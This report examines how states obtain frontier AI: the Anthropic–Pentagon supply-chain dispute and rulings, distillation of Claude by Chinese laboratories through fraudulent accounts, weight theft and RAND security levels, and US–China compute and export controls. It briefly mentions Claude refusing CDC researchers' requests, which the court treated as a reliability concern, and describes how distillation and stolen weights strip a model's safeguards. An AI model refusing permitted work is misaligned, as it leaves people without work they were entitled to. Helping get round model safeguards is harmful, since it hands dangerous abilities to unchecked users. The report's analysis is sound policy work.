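According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had banned: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was less about the two uses than about whether a supplier could forbid them.

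Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone. Manufacturers often make technical judgements of this kind, and Amodei presented this one as knowledge of the model's failures rather than second-guessing of military expertise. This reason is temporary, because models improve. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Amodei gave the example of records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which agencies can legally buy without a warrant. Human analysts could never read all of these records, but a model could assemble them into a profile of almost anyone.

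The surveillance argument will still apply when the models improve, but it is harder for a supplier to make because legislators normally decide what the law should forbid. Khlaaf is uneasy with both sides. She told The Intercept that private corporations now make decisions in warfare that belong to the state, both by recommending targets and by setting the guardrails. In her view, a company's choice of good limits is little comfort, because it could choose worse ones next year. The strongest reply for Anthropic is that a company is entitled to choose what it sells, and that Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

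### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite answers.

Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August 2026. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national-security system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government had backed away from that claim by the time of the ruling. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, that they were "very close here" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government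 had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down the designation, the ban on contractors' dealings with the company and Trump's government-wide order.

The second case, brought under a 2018 supply-chain law, went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on the order of events. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept hiring it. The government acted only when the company turned down a contract term, so the majority saw a commercial dispute rather than retaliation for speech.

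The majority also read the 2018 law as not requiring a bad motive. The judges wrote that what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court therefore didn't need to disagree with Lin about the other law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law required malice too.

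The two courts weighed the same incidents differently. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had reportedly questioned one military operation. The appeals judges considered these incidents reasonable grounds to fear that Claude might fail in combat. Lin had noted that the researchers were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

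Part of the conflict comes from confusion about the time scale. Anthropic cannot switch off a copy of Claude in the middle of a battle, but it could train the next version to refuse more. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which would probably catch a broad change but perhaps not a subtle one. The same is true of OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models the Pentagon chose instead.

As a result, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' work for it, while civilian agencies may keep using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Leon Panetta,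 a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

The administration opposed the rehearing petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. In early December 2026 the petition was still pending and the designation was still in force.

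### Taking Claude out

The Pentagon took longer to stop using Claude than Hegseth had planned. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the work on Palantir's Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude until late September for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran, and that it was built into Maven (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The accounts may describe different parts of the department, or one may be wrong. A spokesperson then confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

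Michael said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model. He said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he was not a neutral judge. One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let staff build AI agents or connect the models to their email. A department can evidently hold contracts with every leading laboratory and still give its staff a worse version of what the public can buy.

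### China's army and China's companies

No public dispute like Anthropic's has occurred in China, and a Chinese company would have little legal basis for one. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Outsiders do not know how often officials invoke it, or whether companies quietly resist.

Beijing's broader policy is military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping raised to a national strategy in 2015. It aims to have universities, private firms and the armed forces share research, staff and facilities, so that civilian advances reach the military sooner. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, 2021) described the policy as a work in progress, though American officials often speak as if it already gave the People's Liberation Army (PLA) whatever any Chinese company invents.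 State-owned arms makers had long kept outsiders away from defence contracts, and Chinese planners envied the Pentagon's ties with American industry.

Public tenders are the best evidence of what the PLA buys. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State-owned defence groups and research institutes were prominent among the top winners, but many of the repeat winners were private firms with no reported state ownership, most of them founded since 2010. Military-civil fusion therefore seems to be letting new suppliers in, although the notices leave out secret purchases, which may follow a different pattern.

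In October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and tenders and found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could reportedly drive itself on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Tenders and papers are evidence that military units wanted these products and that researchers tested them, but they don't prove that soldiers use them. Researchers also have reason to make their results sound impressive.

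A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and pointed to more than 150 mentions of the company in procurement records. The mentions are documented, but the claim that DeepSeek helped willingly is an inference, at least from what the official made public. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military unit or its contractor can install a model without asking the company, and such use does not by itself show that DeepSeek is a supplier. Researchers linked to the PLA built a military chatbot on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and Meta said it had not given permission.

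The Pentagon publishes its own list of "Chinese military companies," as Congress requires. The January 2025 list named 134 firms, including Tencent, a leading AI developer, which called its inclusion a mistake. Late that year the Pentagon told Congress that Alibaba should be added, and Alibaba denied any military role. Being listed bars a company from Pentagon contracts and discourages investors, but it is not a full sanction.

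Being on the list is weak evidence that a firm does military work, because a firm can qualify merely by contributing to military-civil fusion. The phone maker Xiaomi won its removal from an earlier version in 2021, after a judge found that the Pentagon's case relied partly on an award the Chinese state had given its founder. By a similarly broad test, every American company that signed the July 2025 contracts would count as a military company. Chinese officials can reasonably treat them as such, just as American officials worry about DeepSeek.

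### States without a frontier company

A government with no frontier developer at home can pay for what a developer would need and hope that one emerges. The European Union is doing this with its AI "gigafactories", very large data centres to be funded jointly by public money and private investors. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the plan in February 2025. Each site was to hold about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as the largest public AI centres the EU was then building. In November 2026 she told EU leaders that there would be seven sites, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua.

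A gigafactory provides compute, but somebody must still train a model there, and the researchers able to do it can earn more in California. Most of the suitable chips are also American designs, so the EU would depend on the United States for chips instead of models, and Washington could restrict the supply. A gigafactory would still let European companies and universities adapt open-weight models on computers that no foreign provider can switch off, and some of them might go on to train their own.

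Like the Pentagon, but on a smaller scale, France can get AI from a domestic company, Mistral. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The ministry accepted models weaker than the best American ones in order to have a supplier subject to French law.

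## How do states get AI that others have built?

A government with no frontier company, or with one that trails its rivals, can still get models that foreign companies built. Anyone can download an open-weight model, which is complete but usually some months behind the best. A developer that distils a stronger model gets part of its ability. Someone who steals the stronger model's weights gets all of its ability, without the safeguards its developer put around it.

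### Downloading open weights

Downloading a shared AI model is legal, cheap and open to every state. A state can get the model from a site such as Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and the developer then has no control over that copy. The state can train it further, for example on military documents. For a government like North Korea's, to which no American laboratory would sell, downloading is by far the cheapest route.

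The user still needs chips to run the model, and even developers have struggled to get enough. After releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot admitted to customers that the model was painfully slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* (2025). Mint argues that the chip shortage is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights. If Moonshot cannot buy enough Nvidia chips to serve its customers, an American host that can will run the model instead. American limits on chip sales may therefore have helped make strong Chinese models publicly available.

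The lag does not matter for translating intercepted messages, because a model that was among the best in the world last spring still does that as well as it did then. But a state that wants to find software flaws before its victims repair them needs a newer model. That state also depends on the developer choosing to release the next version, since a company that publishes one model can keep the following one to itself.

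### Learning from another company's model

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and tasks and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model learns more if the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, because it can then imitate the steps as well as the result. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades as rewards. In January 2025, when American officials first accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* noted that fewer than a million samples from a strong model could drastically improve a weaker one.

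AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions without objection, but distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service is disputed. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. It said the laboratories had gone through resellers because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

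MiniMax was the heaviest user. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek asked Claude for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

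The campaigns then grew. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it knew of, and Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
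| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. One came from a user analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese army. DeepSeek relayed login details for a Russian government database. Some Chinese citizens had unknowingly put sensitive material into a foreign AI product, which China's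 security minister was warning them not to do that same month.

Outsiders cannot verify much of this, because only Anthropic can see its logs, although it says that other companies observed some of the same activity. In July, the White House said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). In September, Anthropic wrote that Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, a less capable line of models. It mentioned Fable only as a target that Zhipu had tried and given up on.

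### How much did distillation help?

Anthropic argued in February that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The company has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with them and supports limits on chip sales to China. If Chinese progress comes from copying, it does not show that the limits have failed.

Better evidence that laboratories gain from distillation comes from what happened when it became harder. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that they had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The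 sources are anonymous, but Moonshot would have had no reason to look for new models to distil if it gained little from distillation.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the design of the model's neural network, which may well be partly true. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mostly affects post-training, while the large pre-training runs that produce the raw model depend on compute. A laboratory can therefore use a competitor's answers to turn a good raw model into a good product faster, but it still has to make the raw model.

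The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the benefit. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but they could still meet Anthropic's definition of a successful attack. That definition starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts, each of which may contain several exchanges, provided that they produce a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report on ai.rud.is. Anthropic tested its defences by training models on transcripts of Claude's work. The defences clearly reduced what the models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get round them.

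Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges collected to train it hardly touch on those subjects, because better general reasoning helps in both. Whether a distilled model is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether its developer adds new safeguards.

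### Is distillation theft?

The American government increasingly treats distillation as theft. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against firms whose covert, industrial-scale distillation crossed "the line into IP theft". At meetings in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific, an American official told Reuters (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

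Distillation is not in itself illegal. Naveen Rao of the American software company Databricks compared it to carmakers buying one another's engines to take them apart. That comparison covers learning from a competitor's product, but not using fake identities and stolen payment cards, as Anthropic says the resellers did. American companies are also in an awkward position to complain, since they trained their own models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in its report on the February accusations.

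The Chinese government's known role in distillation is indirect. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and official documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories. Anthropic attributes the distillation campaigns to companies and has offered no evidence that the Chinese government ordered them. The government could still benefit, since its agencies can use whatever the companies learn.

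American law gives Washington few tools against large-scale unauthorised distillation. Export controls did not cover it when Anthropic asked for the government's help in June, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) states the sceptics' view in its title. Even if closed models were policed perfectly, developers could still run and distil open-weight models at home, without an account that anyone could ban.

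### What a thief gets

A state that steals a closed model's weights can run the model without the filters its developer uses to block dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with such filters, and gives Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at hacking, only to invited organisations. Because the filters run alongside the model, someone who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

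A thief who has a model's weights also needs its architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights, and chips to run the model, according to the nonprofit research organisation RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND (2024)). RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. Those figures are old, but the gap between them explains why weights are worth stealing.

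How much a thief gains also depends on which models are freely available. According to ai.rud.is, Zhipu's freely available GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Mythos 5, which would make stealing Mythos pointless. If the usual estimates are right and the best American models lead by some months, a thief gains that lead plus any abilities the developer has withheld from the public, but the stolen model starts to become outdated immediately.

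### RAND's five security levels

The scale that companies and officials now use to discuss this danger comes from a 2024 RAND report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each class as the protection needed to stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
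|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary good practice, such as a second login step and updated software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Best practice applied everywhere, with weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, and two independent layers of defence |
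| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a network cut off from the outside world, except those serving customers, and eight layers |

The two highest levels concern hostile states. American agencies belong in the same class as Chinese ones here, and one of RAND's examples of the scale of state hacking is the 231 cyber operations that American spies carried out in 2011. A Chinese laboratory that doesn't release its best model needs these protections too.

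RAND researchers listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from fooling an employee to a military takeover of the building. They asked experts how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method. The experts put an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's machine-learning software at less than 20% and a top state's at more than 80%, according to RAND's summary. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for states.

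These figures are rough averages of opinion about one step of a theft from an ordinary technology company with only SL1 protection, so they do not mean that China has an 80% chance of stealing a model from OpenAI. But a state can try many times. National-security experts also told the researchers that the vast majority of the elite state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on public cases would be too low.

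The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but hardly at all about the top of the scale. Some thought that SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national-security agencies.

*Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published on 25 August 2026, sets out 262 controls for reaching the middle security level. They are adapted from an American government standard and are meant to counter the 31 methods of attack that RAND considers most feasible. A company could put them in place in stages within six to 12 months. The controls are designed to stop organised crime and insiders, so a company that adopted all of them would still not be safe from a determined foreign intelligence service.

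### Where the leading laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below it, citing two people familiar with the matter (Protothema, 2026). The assessments are not public, and Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, 2026).

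Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, that defence against advanced states needed more investment, and that companies and government had to work together on this national-security problem. OpenAI said model security was among its main priorities and it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Two days before the report, the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although officials added that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. A spy who stole the weights of a model that can make such discoveries might be able to repeat them.

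Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that it designed its protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. It does not believe that any frontier developer can yet stop these attackers. That fits a rating just under SL3, because RAND expects an SL3 company to cope with insiders.

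Anthropic also expects model weights to become harder to protect. New data centres from many suppliers, with uneven security, give attackers more targets, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders are improving theirs. As Anthropic makes it harder to distil Claude through fake accounts, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The Financial Times offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models, according to the Israeli news site Ynet (2026). The closest known cases are two leaks and an attack on a data centre. A Meta model leaked onto the internet in 2023, and a Mistral model did in 2024. According to RAND, at least one of them, and arguably both, ranked among the most capable models of the time. Officials and data-centre operators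 told the consultancy Gladstone AI about an attack on an American company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property, but Gladstone named neither the company nor what they took (TIME's *Exclusive Report*, 2025).

Contractors working for Anthropic's suppliers exploited a flaw to use models without permission, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. They took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip. A capable intelligence service would hide its access more carefully, so the lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened.

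### What secrecy costs

To improve a model, researchers retrain it, examine what happens inside it and run thousands of tests, and many of these jobs are easiest with direct access to the weights. Security specialists want to restrict that access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

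The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Zhipu planned GLM-5.5 with about three trillion parameters, which would fill at least three terabytes. If outgoing data were limited to one megabyte a second, copying such a model would take more than a month, giving defenders a good chance of noticing. Some of the experts thought such a limit would barely disturb legitimate work, while others thought it would severely harm that work and still not stop a thief.

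At SL5 the inconvenience becomes extreme. If a critical system fails, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose the problem.

Secrecy also slows the exchange of ideas within a company. According to a Financial Times report of July 2025, summarised by the Ukrainian news site Babel, OpenAI staff developing o1, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was also inside the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the model in a shared office. Researchers outside the tent could not spot mistakes in the work or borrow ideas from it. The company also kept much of its technology on computers disconnected from the internet and required a fingerprint to enter some rooms. The same report mentioned a fear that anxiety about Chinese spying would feed hostility towards the many employees of Asian origin, on whom the laboratories depend.

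From early April 2026, Anthropic put tightening security ahead of other work across the company, including research. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and paused most new features, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most teams had met their targets by early summer. After the Financial Times report, a spokesman said Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and transferred dozens of staff to security.

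A six-week delay would use up a large part of a lead estimated at two to seven months. But a successful theft would erase the whole lead at once, and a rival that could steal each new model would benefit from every dollar the victim spent on faster development. A laboratory that fears foreign competition therefore has a selfish reason to accept some delay, as long as its domestic competitors accept it too.

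### Should governments require protection, or supply it?

A company that slows down to protect its weights bears the whole loss of time and customers itself. If a hostile state steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals or power grids, most of the harm falls on people who were never the company's customers. Companies therefore have reason to protect their models less than the public would want. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A rule that bound every American developer would also keep careful developers from losing ground to careless American rivals, although it would not bind developers in China.

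SL3 looks practical to require because RAND has listed the controls and judged that companies can adopt them within a year. A legal duty to reach SL4 or SL5 would be much harder to write because experts disagree about which measures work at those levels, and some of the necessary equipment did not exist in 2024. RAND warned that year that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own weaknesses, and said that its levels were not meant as a compliance regime.

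This is why Rosen wants the state to provide part of the protection, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Intelligence agencies know how foreign intelligence services break in, partly because they do it themselves. But RAND's list of serious breaches at heavily defended organisations includes several American intelligence agencies. Companies may also hesitate to let the government into their most sensitive systems after seeing the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic.

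Independent safety testing can weaken security, because each outside evaluator given access to a company's internal systems is one more person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe, blackmail or hack. On the day the Financial Times published its report, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, called for evaluators to have this access so that they could check what the models can do and whether the safeguards work.

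## Who is ahead, and do chip export controls keep a rival behind?

In 2026 American models led Chinese ones on every broad measure, but estimates of the lead range from under 3% on some tests to seven months or more. The American advantage in computing power is larger. Since 2022 the US government has tried to protect that lead by limiting which chips Chinese companies can buy and, since November 2026, which chips they can rent.

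### Why the scores disagree

The gap is smallest on benchmarks, which test many models on the same questions or tasks. Stanford HAI's 2026 index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found almost the same gap on another benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Even so, only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

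A 3% gap in scores can understate how far the Chinese model is behind, because the leading models all score above 80 and a better model has little room to show its advantage. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100, about 14% more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's lost.

The measured gap between models also depends heavily on the choice of tests. The independent tester Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the model scored 55, three points behind the leader (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). About a month later, Kimi stood at 47 and a new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap grew partly because Anthropic had released a stronger model. But Kimi's own score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed its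 method and added tests, including one of how often a model makes things up, on which Chinese models did worse.

A third kind of score comes from users of the website Arena, who compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the third week of November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 1488 and ranked 22nd. Under the usual formula for such ratings, this 39-point gap means voters would prefer Google's model about 56% of the time. Arena is a better guide to which answers people like than to what a model can do at its limit. Fable 5.2 ranked seventh there, and Kimi K3 ranked above its successor.

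### Measuring the lead in months

Another approach is to measure how long ago an American model first reached a Chinese model's current level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, using an index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi for 12 days before it published the weights, so the lag at launch was 52 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so China leads among models that anyone can download.

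Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a longer delay. On its index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. An average over several years is less sensitive to the latest release, but it includes the period before Chinese laboratories sped up. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months.

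The measured gap between the same models can vary depending on whether developers have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, but they cannot see private ones, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. The gap also depends on how analysts define it, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Companies release models in jumps, so the follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's, and the delay depends on which of the two an analyst picks.

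President Trump has said the American lead is "at least a year", but only the widest gap in Epoch AI's record is that large. His claim could still be true of unreleased models, since, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. Chinese laboratories may be holding models back too, so the public measures cannot show whether he is right.

### The gap in compute

The American lead is widest in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which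 relies partly on satellite images of the cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would therefore have more than a million. China's total is much less certain, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

A country with so much less compute can still be only months behind in models because ability rises slowly with compute. Each further step in performance has tended to need several times as much compute, so a large shortfall in chips produces a modest shortfall in scores. The follower also knows which methods worked, so it doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments, and it can distil the leader's models. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, which leaves less for developing new models. Chinese companies also use some compute located outside China.

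Compute makes a larger difference once a model is finished. If two states have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that state is more powerful, for example when searching an enemy's software for flaws.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian concludes that China is held back by its supply of advanced chips and memory, which American export controls target. Politicians worried about China often point to its other strengths, such as electricity and talent. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power helps a laboratory run inefficient chips, but it cannot replace chips the laboratory does not have. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

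### How the controls developed

An export control forbids companies to sell listed goods to certain countries without a licence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for chips. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, but the US government claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the rules apply worldwide.

The United States first imposed broad controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the aim as cutting off China's whole AI industry from high-end chips. American officials did not believe they could deny chips to the Chinese army alone, because military-civil fusion tied the army to private companies.

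The first rule restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. Officials had also underestimated how far a developer could get by using many slower chips. A second rule in October 2023 tightened the technical limits and covered companies based in China wherever they took delivery.

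The Biden administration went much further in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system and would have controlled exports of some closed models' weights. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump then loosened other restrictions, partly in exchange for materials China controls. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had to resume sales to China before China would resume shipments of critical supply-chain materials. In November 2025 Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies. In return Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products (Squire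 Patton Boggs (2025)).

From 15 January 2026 American officials also began to judge licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The conditions included checks against unauthorised remote use. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker sold to American customers, according to the Federal Register, which is a generous ceiling. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. American rules count an H200 the same as an H100, so three million would be about 37 times Horinger's capacity.

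### How a gap opened and closed

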